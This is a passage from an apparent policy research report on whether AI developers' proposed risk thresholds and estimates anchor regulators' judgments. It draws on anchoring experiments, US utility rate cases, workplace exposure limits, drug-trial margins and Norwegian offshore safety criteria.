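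Englich mentions that, in the same work, higher demands also made participants think it more likely that the defendant had caused the injuries, although the amount requested has no obvious bearing on that. Reviewers may find it just as hard to separate judgments of fact from judgments of value. If Heron's company proposes a lax threshold, the institute might accept more risk and also, for no good reason, estimate the risk differently.

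Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie studied more than 600 trial judges in three countries for *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (2015) and found that misleading reference points affected the damages and sentences the judges set in hypothetical cases. Bystranowski and colleagues calculated four effect sizes from this work, ranging from 0.14 to 0.95, in comparisons with 58 to 150 judges. Professional judges evidently respond more strongly to some numbers than to others.

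Legal caps on damages are particularly relevant to risk thresholds. A cap limits what a court may award but doesn't indicate the right amount in a given case. Englich cites experiments in which caps nevertheless increased awards, and others in which a high cap on punitive damages made awards larger and more variable. In the meta-analysis, the five comparisons of a cap with no cap have an average d of 0.99, though five is too few for a precise estimate. If reviewers respond the same way, an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 could make a risk of 1 in 20,000 seem acceptable to someone who would otherwise have asked for 1 in a million.

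### Auditors

An auditor's work resembles a safety review even more closely. A client with an interest in the answer supplies a figure, such as the value of its stock, with supporting records, and the auditor decides whether the figure is right. Englich counts Joyce and Biddle's 1981 study of auditors among those in which professional experience did not reduce anchoring.

The effect of a client's figure is harder to interpret than that of a random sentencing demand, because the client's figure is usually informative. Suppose two groups of auditors receive the same invoices and stock counts, but one group reads that the client has recorded $10 million and the other that it has recorded $12 million. If their average estimates are $10.5 million and $11.5 million, the anchoring index is 0.5. That may be too high, too low or right, depending on how often clients make mistakes and how informative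 the invoices and stock counts are.

Auditors can often find that out, because they can count the stock and see how far off the client was. Over the years they learn which figures to trust. A reviewer of catastrophic risks gets almost no such feedback. If Heron's company estimates the risk at 4 in a million per year and no attack occurs for ten years, the institute will have learned almost nothing about whether the true figure was 4 or 400 in a million. So even a reassuring result for auditors would not settle the question for AI safety cases.

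### Public officials who set limits and ratings

In *Designing to Debias* (2020), Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom, recruited through an online platform. About 31 percent were managers, and most of the participants worked in education, health care or administration. The researchers repeated two experiments that Bellé, Cantarelli and Belardinelli had run in Italy, and added an exercise intended to reduce anchoring.

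In one task, participants imagined running the public relations office of a medium-sized municipality and set the maximum number of working days staff could take to answer citizens' emails. Before answering, half considered whether the limit should be higher or lower than 2 working days, and the other half considered whether it should be higher or lower than 90. The task resembles choosing a risk threshold because participants set a standard and there is no true answer to estimate.

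In the other task, participants rated a subordinate from 0 to 100. The subordinate had met most goals, got on well with colleagues and shown moderate creativity. Participants read that they had given this person either 51 or 91 the year before, and considered whether this year's rating should be higher or lower.

In each task, half of the participants also did the consider-the-opposite exercise, in which they listed two reasons why the low number might be too low or the high number too high, depending on which they had seen. The researchers asked for only two reasons because people they consulted beforehand found it hard to think of a third. In earlier research on a different bias, asking for ten reasons had failed, perhaps because people who struggle to think of objections conclude that the number must be right.

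| Task | Average after low number | Average after high number | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer (2 or 90) | 3.69 | 23.73 | 0.23 |
| Days to answer, with exercise | 5.20 | 19.00 | 0.16 |
| Rating (51 or 91) | 69.69 | 88.24 | 0.46 |
| Rating, with exercise | 71.73 | 81.56 | 0.25 |

Without the exercise, the gap between the two groups was very large (d = 1.37 for the time limits and 1.96 for the ratings). The exercise reduced the gap by 31 percent for time limits and 47 percent for ratings. All four averages moved in the intended direction, and each change was statistically significant.

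It is less clear whether the exercise improved judgments. The experiment had no group that answered without seeing a number, so it doesn't show what participants would have chosen on their own. The instructions also told participants in which direction the number might be wrong. Being asked to write down two reasons why 90 days is too long is a fairly strong hint to choose fewer, and participants might follow it even if 90 days were sensible. A reviewer of a developer's risk estimate can at least guess the likely direction of the error from the developer's incentives.

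Managers did not resist the numbers noticeably better than other staff. Their average time limits were 3.42 and 18.80 days, compared with 3.82 and 25.80 for employees, and the effect sizes were almost the same (1.42 and 1.39). In the rating task, the numbers moved managers' ratings further apart than employees' ratings, by 21 points rather than 17. The exercise also produced no significant change among managers who had seen 90 days. Nagtegaal and colleagues did not plan these comparisons and warn against relying on them, because each group contained fewer than a hundred managers.

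How similar the Italian and British results look depends on the measure. Bellé and colleagues' Italian participants set average limits of 32 days after seeing the low number and 53 after seeing the high one. This gap of 21 days is nearly the same as the British gap of 20, so the anchoring index is almost identical. But d was only 0.41 in Italy, because answers there varied much more from person to person. The ratios also differ, since the British limits after the high number were more than six times those after the low number, while the Italian ones were less than twice as high. On a logarithmic scale, calculated from the averages, the index is about 0.49 for Britain and 0.13 for Italy.

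The same difficulty would arise with risk thresholds. Suppose that regulators' own thresholds have a standard deviation of two powers of ten. If a developer's proposal made every threshold ten times laxer, d would be only 0.5, conventionally a medium effect. If the d of 0.62 from the corrected legal studies carried over to regulators whose thresholds had a standard deviation of one power of ten, those who saw the laxer proposal would set thresholds about four times higher. Nobody has shown that the effect does carry over, but if it did, it would not be negligible, even on a scale of tiny probabilities.

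Explaining the bias to people seems less effective than asking for objections. Cantarelli, Belle and Belardinelli (2018), in *Behavioral Public HR*, surveyed 602 nursing staff at a local health authority in northern Italy. They again used a previous rating of 51 or 91, but half the participants first read that last year's score should not influence this year's. Ratings averaged 13.8 points higher after the high number, an index of 0.35, and the explanation made no detectable difference.

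Some of the effect in both rating experiments may be sensible use of information, because last year's rating is not an arbitrary number. A vague description such as "satisfactory results" leaves some doubt about how good this year's performance was, and a colleague who was excellent last year has probably not become mediocre. The email task is stronger evidence of bias in this respect, although some participants may have taken the 2 or the 90 as a hint about what was normal.

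Cantarelli and colleagues also tested something closer to deference. Participants chose between two diagnostic instruments with the same price, one of which was slightly better in accuracy, ease of use and durability. With no other information, 15 percent recommended the inferior instrument, compared with 30 percent of those who read that the regional government's guidelines favoured it. A warning did help here, as only 11 percent followed the guidelines after reading that official recommendations can lead people to choose worse products. The groups had about 60 people each, and the increase from 15 to 30 percent narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, the contrast suggests that reviewers may find it easier to stop deferring than to stop anchoring.

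### Starting points for value judgments

A developer's threshold is a proposal about values, so experiments in which someone suggests a starting point for a value judgment are also relevant. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, studied a method analysts use to turn preferences into numbers. The analyst looks for the level of some quality whose value is halfway between those of the worst and best levels. For a commute of 0 to 60 minutes, someone who finds the first half hour tolerable and the second unbearable might put the halfway point at 45 minutes. The analyst usually suggests a level first, and the decision-maker accepts or changes it.

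The experiment had 320 participants. The analyst's starting point changed the values they assigned to different levels, and therefore the overall scores of the options they were comparing. The effect was smaller when people were given a second starting point from the opposite direction, or no starting point. The method was supposed to draw out what people already wanted, but the analyst partly determined the answer. A regulator who first discusses tolerable risk with a developer's proposal already in hand is in a similar position, except that the developer, unlike the analyst, has a stake in the result.

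*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020), a meta-analysis of 53 studies, examines how numbers influence value judgments, measured by what people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it. Early studies found strong and consistent effects, but later studies found weaker and less consistent ones, so the absence of a correct answer does not by itself guarantee strong anchoring.

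### Small probabilities and the form of the question

The units and categories in a question can also influence a reviewer's estimate. Rachlinski and colleagues found that judges imposed shorter sentences when they gave them in months than when they gave them in years. This may be because 18 sounds like more than 1.5, even though 18 months and 1.5 years are the same length of time. For the same reason, a form that asks for Heron's risk "per million years" could produce different answers from one that asks for a percentage per year.

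One of Cantarelli and colleagues' experiments is relevant to how a form should present frequencies. Participants rated how willing they would be to carry out a health project that had succeeded in 75 of 100 organisations or in 1,500 of 2,000. The success rates are identical, but participants who read about 2,000 organisations were 6.5 points less willing on a 100-point scale. The effect of describing failures instead of successes was much larger, with participants who read about 25 failures in 100, or 500 in 2,000, 20 points less willing than those who read about the corresponding successes. Reviewers may likewise react differently to a developer that reports "safeguards stopped 98 percent of attempts" and one that reports "one attempt in fifty got through", even though the results are the same.

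Lists of possible outcomes can also act as anchors. Sun and colleagues, summarising earlier research, explain that people who have little idea how likely the listed outcomes are may start by giving each the same probability and then adjust too little. Suppose a form has two boxes, "no serious attack" and "serious attack". Someone who starts this way gives an attack a 50 percent chance. If the form instead has one box for no attack and three for attacks by states, organised groups and individuals, the same person starts at 75 percent. A sensible reviewer would move well away from either figure, but could still adjust too little and give a higher estimate on the second form. The developer often draws up the list of routes to harm in its risk model, so it can influence the reviewer in this way before it gives any probabilities.

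Anchoring extends to estimates about catastrophes. A 1989 study by Plous, cited in Mussweiler and Englich (2005), found it in estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war. But the risks in Heron's safety case are too small to express well on a percentage scale. On a slider marked from 0 to 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million look the same, and someone who wants to express either must pick zero or a number that is far too high. An experiment on small risks should let participants answer in powers of ten or as "1 in" some number, and should compare more than one format before attributing a difference to the developer's figure.

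### Language models as second readers

An institute short of staff might ask a language model to read a safety case and give its own estimate. That estimate would be of little use if it simply followed the developer's. The very high index in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* applies only to invented quantities. If the model had a complete safety case to analyse, it would be justified in giving the developer's number much less weight, and the index might be lower too.

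The institute can measure this before it relies on a model. It could prepare copies of Heron's safety case that differ only in the company's estimate and submit each in a separate session. The estimate might be 4 in 10 million in one copy and 4 in 10,000 in another. If the model's average estimate is 2 in a million for the first copy and 2 in 100,000 for the second, the index is 0.33. A third copy with no estimate would show whether one of the figures has more influence. The institute could repeat the test with numbers labelled as random to separate learning from anchoring.

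This test is much easier to run on a model than on people, because a model in a new session has no memory of the previous copy. But the developer's other figures have to change to match the new number. If the summary gives 4 in 10,000 while three factors elsewhere multiply to 4 in a million, the model may detect the contradiction or recover the original estimate, and the test will measure something other than anchoring.

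A low index would not make the model an independent reviewer. Several sessions with the same model may repeat the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately. Averaging several answers is not a general solution either, because the 2026 paper on multi-estimate elicitation found, as its title states, that asking for several estimates does not uniformly debias a model. Even if the model's own estimate is sound, a summary that opens with the company's figure of 4 in a million will pass the anchor on to the human reader.

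### How robust the effect is

Some kinds of anchoring have failed to replicate. Replication Index, a blog about the credibility of psychological research, describes a replication of incidental anchoring, the supposed influence of numbers that people merely notice. The replication found a tiny, non-significant effect (d = 0.04). This disagreed with an analysis of the published studies, even though that analysis tried to correct for publication bias, which is a reason to treat corrected figures such as the 0.40 and 0.62 for legal decisions with caution. Bystranowski and colleagues themselves note that such corrections work poorly when the true effect differs between studies, as it probably does here.

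The broader literature gives more support to ordinary anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports that the average effect remains large after accounting for extensive publication bias, but it also finds evidence that random numbers have a reduced effect or none. That evidence casts some doubt on the dice experiments, which are among the most famous demonstrations of anchoring in professionals. It also suggests that people may respond to ordinary anchors partly because they expect them to be informative. A developer's number is not random, so the weaker results for random numbers do not show that it is harmless.

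Expertise reduces the effect a little, if at all. In the meta-analysis of legal decisions, d was 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for laypeople when researchers compared people given a number with people given none, and 0.84 and 0.94 when they compared people given high and low numbers. Neither difference was statistically significant. The earlier meta-analysis of negotiations also found somewhat weaker anchoring among professionals, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either. *What have I just done* notes that estate agents, judges and doctors have all shown anchoring within their own fields, and that knowing about German cars did not protect people from it when they estimated car prices.

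These studies mostly define expertise as membership of a profession, which may be too crude because professions differ in how much feedback their members get. A judge with 20 years of experience may never have learned whether a sentence of six months would have been better than nine, whereas a weather forecaster learns every day whether the forecast was right. Someone who has estimated the failure rate of a particular valve and then watched a thousand of them in service should need an outside figure much less. Few regulators of frontier AI can have that kind of experience with the risks that concern them most.

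Paying people for accurate answers did not reduce anchoring in the original 1974 experiment, but *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds evidence that incentives, like debiasing exercises, can weaken it. A regulator has strong reasons to be accurate, but incentives help only if it can tell whether to adjust up or down. If the institute does not know whether 4 in a million is too high or too low, greater motivation may lead it to read the same evidence more carefully but still stay near that number.

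Some researchers have found that plaintiffs who demand absurd amounts receive less, perhaps because they lose credibility. Others found that awards kept rising even with extremely high demands. Bystranowski and colleagues divided the numbers in their studies by size. The average d, compared with giving no number, was 0.43 for low numbers, 0.59 for medium ones and 0.19 for high ones, but the last figure comes from only five effect sizes and the differences were not significant. An absurd threshold might backfire on a developer, but one that is ten times too lax might not look absurd in a field where official standards differ by a factor of 100,000.

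A rival number might reduce anchoring, but the evidence is inconsistent. When experimenters compared a number with none, d was 0.40 if participants also saw a counter-anchor, such as a lower offer from the defendant, and 0.63 if they did not. When experimenters compared high numbers with low ones, the average effect was larger in studies with a counter-anchor than in those without, 1.18 versus 0.84. Both results come from comparing different studies, so the counter-anchor may not have caused either one.

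### The step from these experiments to a safety review

None of these experiments gave regulators a safety case and varied only the developer's threshold. The email task comes closest to choosing a standard, and the legal studies come closest to a professional receiving a proposal from an interested party. We can't estimate from either how often a developer's number changes a decision to approve or refuse.

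Safety case reviews differ from these experiments in time and detail. Bystranowski and colleagues classified written legal materials as rich if they exceeded 1,000 words, while a safety case may run to hundreds of pages. Rich materials produced slightly weaker effects than short ones when studies compared a number with no number (d of 0.43 against 0.55), but almost the same effects when they compared high and low numbers (0.91 against 0.95). More evidence might help a reviewer form a separate view, but it might also give the reviewer more material to defend the developer's number, especially if the developer selected that evidence.

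Most of these participants also decided alone and had no contact afterwards with the person who supplied the number. A regulator can send questions back, consult colleagues and reject a case it does not understand. Other people can correct an anchored judgment unless they all read the same figure first. Regulators may also have to justify a decision in public, which could make them more careful or encourage them to choose whatever figure is easiest to defend. The surveys cannot show which effect is stronger.

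A direct experiment would not be hard to design. Experienced reviewers would each receive the same Heron file with a proposed threshold of 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million, or no threshold. They would record the highest risk they would accept, their own estimate of Heron's risk, and whether they would approve or refuse. Another group would see the same thresholds described as arbitrary examples, which would help separate anchoring from anything reviewers infer from the company's choice. Varying the company's risk estimate in a separate part of the experiment would show whether reviewers treat facts and values differently.

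Finding enough reviewers would be difficult. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a d of 0.62 in the accepted level of risk, the experiment would need about 41 people in each group. For a d of 0.40, it would need about 98. Decisions to approve or refuse contain less information than numbers, so detecting a rise in approvals from 50 to 60 percent would take nearly 390 people per group. Few countries have that many people who review AI safety cases. Researchers could ask each reviewer to judge several different systems with a mixture of high and low thresholds, or recruit reviewers from nuclear power, aviation and medicine. Reviewers in those fields are more numerous and have professional experience, but many would already have their own industry's standard firmly in mind, while frontier AI reviewers have no equally settled standard.

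## Regulators' records of requested and approved figures

Regulators' files record real decisions, while experiments use invented cases with no real consequences. But an experiment can hold the evidence fixed and change only the number, whereas in the files companies choose the figures they propose, with the regulator in mind. The best files come from US electricity and gas regulation, where the disputed figure is a profit rate. The files on workplace chemicals and drug trials are thinner but closer to a safety review, because the disputed figure is an amount of harm or lost benefit that someone proposes to tolerate.

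### Returns on equity for US utilities

Most Americans buy electricity from a company with a local monopoly, and a state commission controls its prices. The company files a "rate case" listing the costs it wants to recover from customers. These include a return for shareholders, called the return on equity. The company proposes a rate of return, and the commission sets it. If a company has $10 billion of power lines and other assets, half of it shareholders' money, each percentage point of return is worth $50 million a year. The commission is supposed to grant what investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Nobody can observe that figure directly, so companies and consumer groups estimate it with financial models and often reach very different answers.

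In their working paper *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (2025), Dunkle Werner and Jarvis analysed about 3,600 cases decided between 1980 and 2022. *Ratemaking for a Reliable Grid* (2026), from the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, has newer figures for electricity. The Alliance is a think tank, and its paper defends the current system. The table gives averages in percent.

| Figure | Requested | Approved | Difference |
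|---|---|---|---|
| Return on equity, electricity, 1980–2022 | 13.16 | 12.28 | 0.88 |
| Return on equity, gas, 1980–2022 | 12.88 | 11.87 | 1.01 |
| Cost of debt, electricity, 1980–2022 | 7.43 | 7.38 | 0.05 |
| Cost of debt, gas, 1980–2022 | 7.29 | 7.18 | 0.11 |
| Return on equity, electricity, 2020 to June 2026 | 10.26 | 9.69 | 0.57 |

In the newer data, commissions granted less than the company requested in 92 of 105 cases, so they clearly do more than approve requests. But the average difference between request and decision doesn't show how much the requests influence the commissions. Suppose three companies request 10.0, 10.3 and 10.6 percent and receive 9.4, 9.7 and 10.0 percent. The commission might have subtracted 0.6 points from every request, in which case the requests fully determined the decisions. Or it might have worked out its figures independently, while the companies, knowing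 its methods, requested 0.6 points more than they expected to get. The requests would then have had no influence, yet the correlation between request and decision would be perfect in both cases. To measure influence, we need to know what the commission would have granted if the same company had requested more.

A regulator may approve a figure close to the one requested because the figure is easy to verify, rather than out of deference. Commissions, for example, approve almost exactly the cost of debt that companies request. Much of a company's debt has a known interest rate, so the commission can check the request and the company gains little by inflating it.

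*The Determination of the Allowed Rate of Return in a Formal Regulatory Hearing* (Joskow, 1972) is the oldest study of the request's influence. Joskow modelled the decisions of New York's commission and found that the return it allowed depended on the size of the request, how reasonable the request was, and whether the hearing included testimony about the cost of capital. He concluded that the commission consistently used the information it received, which seems more like learning than anchoring. But the sample was only 20 cases from the 1960s, too few to distinguish between the two.

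A company's request may be informative about its risk. *Some Determinants of Allowed Rates of Return on Equity to Electric Utilities* reports that commissions allow higher returns to riskier companies, whose investors need more compensation. If riskier companies also request higher returns, requests and decisions will rise together even if commissions consider only risk. In a study that left out risk, this correlation would look like the requests influencing the decisions.

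Later research is mostly about whether approved returns are too high. Rode and Fischbeck (2019), in *Regulated equity returns*, examined 1,596 electricity cases from 1980 to 2018. Approved returns averaged 5.1 percentage points above the yield on government bonds, and the standard financial model could not explain why this premium grew over the period. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that excessive returns cost customers about $7 billion a year. Anchoring on high requests would produce this pattern, but so would regulatory capture, and Rode and Fischbeck did not analyse the requested returns.

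Commissions may also be anchoring on other numbers, such as round numbers and the company's previous return. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the average approved return levelled off at 10 percent while interest rates kept falling, and its researchers Rode and Fischbeck suspect that regulators hesitate to go below a round number. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that commissions choose whole numbers surprisingly often. In 69 electricity cases since 2020 for which the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure had both the previous and the new return, commissions left the return unchanged 42 percent of the time and moved it by more than half a percentage point in only six cases. Commissions also compare companies with their neighbours, which slows change further. The average for electricity was 9.84 percent in 2025 and again in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global's *Average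 gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026). Companies can look up all these numbers before deciding what to ask for, so a study of requests has to account for them.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that rate cases litigated to a decision produced returns 0.27 to 0.35 points lower than cases that settled. This may reflect anchoring, if the company's opening request has more influence in a negotiation. It may also reflect capture, if commissions close to the industry both settle more readily and grant more. Unusually modest requests could help distinguish the two, since only anchoring should make a commission stricter, though even a captured commission might hesitate to grant more than the company wanted.

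The record also leaves out requests that companies preferred not to make. Companies usually decide when to file, and Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that for each extra year a return stayed in force, the gap between it and government bond yields was about 0.14 percentage points wider. Companies apparently keep a generous return for as long as they can and file again quickly when their return becomes unfavourable. Many of the missing requests are therefore low ones, from times when interest rates had fallen. This timing may also help explain why approved returns rise faster after an increase in bond yields than they fall after a decrease. This asymmetry is stronger in companies' requests, as we would expect if commissions partly followed them, but timing alone might produce it.

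Changes in interest rates during a case offer a better test. Proceedings last about ten months on average, so a commission might decide two similar cases in December that were filed months apart. One company filed in February, when bond yields were 4 percent, and asked for 10.2 percent. The other filed in June, after yields had risen to 5 percent, and asked for 10.7. By December both companies face the same financial markets, so the half-point difference between their requests is almost no evidence of what investors now require. If the second company receives 0.2 points more, and the same happens on average across many such pairs, the anchoring index is 0.4. Learning, capture and strategic bidding could not easily explain this, provided that the companies did not foresee the rise in yields.

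Researchers would have to exclude companies that updated their requests while their cases were pending. They would also have trouble separating the effect of the request from that of the expert testimony filed with it, which would be equally out of date. Even so, the necessary dates and figures already exist for thousands of cases.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis suggest that commissions estimate the cost of equity themselves before consulting on it, so that the regulator's figure anchors the discussion. They do not test whether the company's request currently does so. If some states adopted the change a few years before others, researchers could compare how closely decisions followed requests before and after the change. A bill introduced in Pennsylvania in 2026 might provide a rougher test. It would cap returns at two percentage points above the ten-year government bond yield, or roughly 6.5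 to 7 percent. Even if it fails, commissioners there will have seen a prominent low number as well as the companies' high ones. But any drop in approved returns could also come from political pressure, so this would be weaker evidence than a comparison of states that changed their procedure at different times.

### Workplace exposure limits

A volunteer committee of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private professional association, sets Threshold Limit Values for the concentrations of chemicals in workplace air. The *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* defines them as conditions under which ACGIH believes nearly all workers can be exposed day after day, over a working lifetime, without adverse health effects. They resemble risk thresholds, but "nearly all" doesn't specify how much harm is tolerated.

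In *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, Castleman and Ziem (1988) examined how the committee set these limits. They found that unpublished communications from companies were important in setting the limits for 104 substances, and that for 15 of these the committee's documentation cited nothing else. They asked for copies and mostly failed to get them. *RACHEL's Environment and Health Weekly*, an advocacy newsletter, later wrote that at least 104 limits were based only on such communications, about seven times as many as Castleman and Ziem had reported.

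The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) then based its 1989 standard for air contaminants on the ACGIH limits. NIOSH, the government's research institute for workplace health, had objected at the hearings. According to the newsletter, it submitted evidence that at least 98 of about 400 proposed limits would not protect workers, and it had already published its own recommendations for 50 of those substances. OSHA also left out 42 substances for which NIOSH had recommended limits, because ACGIH had no limits for them.

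Those 42 omissions look more like deference than anchoring, because OSHA treated the ACGIH list as the default and did not regulate substances missing from it. An agency that was merely anchored would still have set limits for them, perhaps using NIOSH's figures. An agency with hundreds of chemicals to cover has a practical reason to adopt an existing list, since reviewing each substance separately could take decades. But any mistakes or bias in the list then become law without a second opinion.

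*TLVs and Air Pollution Policy* examines guidelines for outdoor air that also relied on the ACGIH limits, and calculates the cancer risk that remained for residents at the permitted levels. A company's letter could thus influence a limit for workers, which then became the starting point for a limit on the air that nearby residents breathe. An official setting the outdoor limit would see no company figure to be suspicious of.

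We can't tell from the record whether anchoring occurred in the ACGIH committee. Castleman and Ziem counted communications, and without copies we don't know how many proposed a limit. Some companies may have supplied sound measurements that were otherwise unavailable, in which case the committee was right to use them. Others may have sent only their reassuring results, or asked for a laxer limit than they needed. A company that found serious harm might have written nothing, so the letters could be misleading even if every one was accurate. Capture is also possible; Castleman (1994), in *ACGIH*, complains that some committee members opposed stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest.

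Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, instead checked the limits against the studies cited for them. In the 1976 edition of the documentation, they found 158 pairs of figures, each giving an exposure and the proportion of people harmed, from references to industrial experience and experiments on people. As their title suggests, they rejected the idea that the limits marked a level below which workers were safe. Such pairs can also indicate how a committee chose its limits. If it set them to protect health, they should follow the evidence of harm. If it accepted what factories had already achieved, they should follow the exposures that companies reported, whatever the harm at those levels. The second pattern would show that industry practice had influenced the limits, but not that a proposed number had.

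ACGIH published its committee's operating procedures in 1989. According to Castleman, it removed the citations to unpublished corporate communications from its 1991–1993 documentation, and he considered this its most disappointing response to the criticism. Removing the citations did not undo any effect those communications had on the limits, and it made that effect harder to trace.

The letters would be the most useful evidence, if companies' archives still hold them. Researchers could compare letters that reported similar measurements but differed in whether they suggested a limit, or in how lax it was. Without the letters, they could still compare ACGIH's limits with NIOSH's for substances where NIOSH had made its own recommendation. If ACGIH's limits were further above NIOSH's for substances with corporate communications than for those without, the companies probably had some influence.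 That comparison could not separate the effect of a suggested limit from the effect of selective evidence or a sympathetic committee.

### Non-inferiority margins in drug trials

Some drug trials aim to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. The non-inferiority margin defines "much worse". Suppose a company tests a new antibiotic against one that cures 80 percent of patients, with a margin of 10 percentage points. The trial succeeds if its results rule out a cure rate more than 10 points below the old drug's. By proposing the margin, the company in effect proposes how much benefit patients may lose. It can defend a loss if the new drug is safer, cheaper or easier to take.

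The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2010 draft guidance separates facts from value judgments. *Through the looking glass* explains that the guidance uses M1 for the existing drug's whole benefit over a placebo and M2 for the largest clinically acceptable loss of that benefit. If 50% of patients would recover on a placebo and 80% on an existing antibiotic, M1 is 30 percentage points, and accepting the loss of a third of that benefit gives an M2 of 10 points. Earlier trials can establish M1, but deciding how much of it may be lost requires a value judgment, so M1 is comparable to a risk estimate and M2 to a risk threshold.

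Companies have a financial reason to prefer a lax margin because it requires fewer patients. If the two drugs are equally effective, the number of patients needed is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the margin. For diabetes drugs, the FDA's 2008 draft guidance suggested a margin of 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points of HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, while the European Medicines Agency (EMA) chose 0.3 in 2011. Moving from 0.4 to 0.3 requires about 78 percent more patients. We know of this difference between the agencies' guidelines, but we have no count of how often they disagree about the same trial and no series of FDA replies comparable to the European one, so we have to drop the US half of the comparison.

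The European data come from Wangge, Putzeist and colleagues (2013), in *Regulatory Scientific Advice on Non-Inferiority Drug Trials*. Companies can ask the EMA for advice before they start a trial. The EMA's advice letters are confidential, but several of the researchers worked with the Dutch medicines regulator and had access to them. They studied 156 letters from 2008 and 2009, in which 86 replies discussed a margin. The EMA supported the company's proposed margin in 42 of these replies, recommended a stricter one in 35 and a laxer one in none, and questioned the justification without suggesting a figure in the other nine.

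The regulators supported the company's plan for analysing the data in 48 of 50 replies, so they evidently objected for a reason rather than by habit. Companies typically asked whether the agency considered a certain margin acceptable, according to an example that Wangge and colleagues reworded to protect confidentiality. That wording makes the company's number the default, and regulators still asked for something stricter 41 percent of the time, which would be hard to reconcile with strong deference or capture.

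The letters do not show whether a company's proposal anchored the regulator. A regulator who would have chosen a margin of 6 points without seeing a proposal might recommend 8 after reading a proposal of 12. The letter would count as a demand for a stricter margin, although the regulator had moved a third of the way toward the company's figure. Agreement is just as ambiguous, because the 42 supported margins may have been well justified, or companies may have copied a figure they knew the agency would accept. Wangge and colleagues could not analyse the reasoning behind the margins because the letters gave few statistical details. Their earlier work found that 22 percent of non-inferiority trials based the margin only on the investigators' assumptions.

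Strategic bidding is plausible because the advice binds neither side and a company can ask again. It can propose 12 points, learn that the agency wants 8, and lose little except time. If companies routinely do this, a 41 percent rate of stricter recommendations reflects lenient opening proposals as much as regulators' independence.

One advantage of advice letters over records of approved drugs is that they include trials that companies later abandoned. Leaving those trials out can make an agency look anchored when it isn't. For example, an agency might ignore proposals and favour a margin of 8 points for half of drugs and 12 for the rest, while companies propose 8 or 12 at random. If companies that proposed 12 give up when they learn that the agency wants 8, then in the remaining trials the agency's own margin is always 12 after a proposal of 12, but averages 10 after a proposal of 8. The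 anchoring index is then 0.5, even though the agency ignored the proposals.

A change in European policy might help to separate the explanations. The EMA had recommended a margin of 10 percent for drugs against bacterial infections, but in 2011 it replaced this figure with general advice on how to determine a margin. If proposals influence regulators, the margins regulators recommended for these drugs should have followed companies' proposals more closely once there was no official figure, relative to any change for drugs whose guidelines stayed the same. Researchers with access to the letters could check this, although the same pattern could appear if companies began to give better reasons for their figures once they could no longer cite the guideline.

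The agency could settle the question more clearly by giving the same file to two assessors and hiding the proposed margin from one of them. Both would see the evidence on the old drug and the company's account of the new drug's advantages, and each would write down a margin before they talked. If, across many files, the assessors who saw the company's margin consistently chose margins closer to it, seeing the number would explain the difference. The other assessor's copy would need careful editing, because an assessor can often work out the margin from the planned sample size.

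## Safety regimes where the operator or the regulator sets the number

Norwegian oil companies write their own risk acceptance criteria and then show that their platforms meet them, while British nuclear operators submit safety cases to a regulator that published its own numbers years earlier. Both regimes use calculated risk to support decisions, so they allow a rough comparison of the effects of who sets the threshold. The failures of the Nimrod safety case and the Boeing 737 MAX certification show how a reviewer can adopt a developer's conclusion even when no one has proposed a threshold.

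### Norwegian offshore petroleum

Section 9 of Norway's Management Regulations requires operators to set acceptance criteria for four risks: harm to people on the installation, loss of its main safety functions, acute pollution and harm to third parties. The regulator, Havtil (formerly the PSA), sets one important limit itself. Accidents that would disable a main safety function, such as a usable escape route, must have a yearly probability below 1 in 10,000.

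That figure is older than the companies' duty to set their own. In 1980 the floating accommodation platform Alexander Kielland lost a leg and capsized, killing 123 people. Guidance from 1981 set a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for each of nine types of accident and 1 in 1,000 for all of them together. *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* (Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation that the regulator commissioned and published in 2021, traces the idea to the "ten-thousand-year wave" that engineers used in design. Regulations in force from 1991 required operators to set their own safety goals and acceptance criteria.

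Companies typically base the level of their criteria on past practice, according to Abrahamsen and colleagues. In *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?*, a second report that the regulator published, Vinnem (2021) found that practically all companies use the same limits and have not changed them for more than 20 years. Statistics on fatal accidents suggest that the actual risk fell almost tenfold over the same period. A platform whose risk started at half the limit would now be at about a twentieth of it. Vinnem writes that nobody has paid attention to this growing gap.

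Many of these criteria use the fatal accident rate, the expected number of deaths per 100 million hours that people spend on the installation. One example in the 2020 evaluation is a maximum of 10. For someone who spends 2,900 hours (about four months) a year offshore, that is a yearly probability of death of roughly 1 in 3,400.

Companies have good reasons to choose lax criteria. An operator must meet any criterion it sets, whatever the cost, and it often has to choose the number before it knows what a particular design would require. A strict criterion could rule out a design that is better overall. Abrahamsen and colleagues found few or no examples of operators tightening their criteria to drive improvement, and they question whether doing so would be rational. They also repeat Abrahamsen and Aven's argument that companies bear only part of the losses from an accident. But they expect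 regulators to set fairly weak limits too, because regulators can't foresee all the consequences of an ambitious limit either.

The companies' criteria for personnel are so lenient that they hardly influence design. The PSA complained that many analyses compare risks with criteria they clearly meet by a wide margin, and called this "trivial" verification. The regulator's limit of 1 in 10,000 has more effect. Project teams under pressure to save money can argue that they need a robust design now, because a later explosion analysis might otherwise show a risk above the limit.

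This contrast suggests that the regulator's number constrains companies more than their own numbers do, but the evidence is imperfect because the two criteria measure different things. The regulator's limit applies to safety functions that designers can strengthen directly, while a fatal accident rate averages many hazards, some of which depend on how people work once the platform is running.

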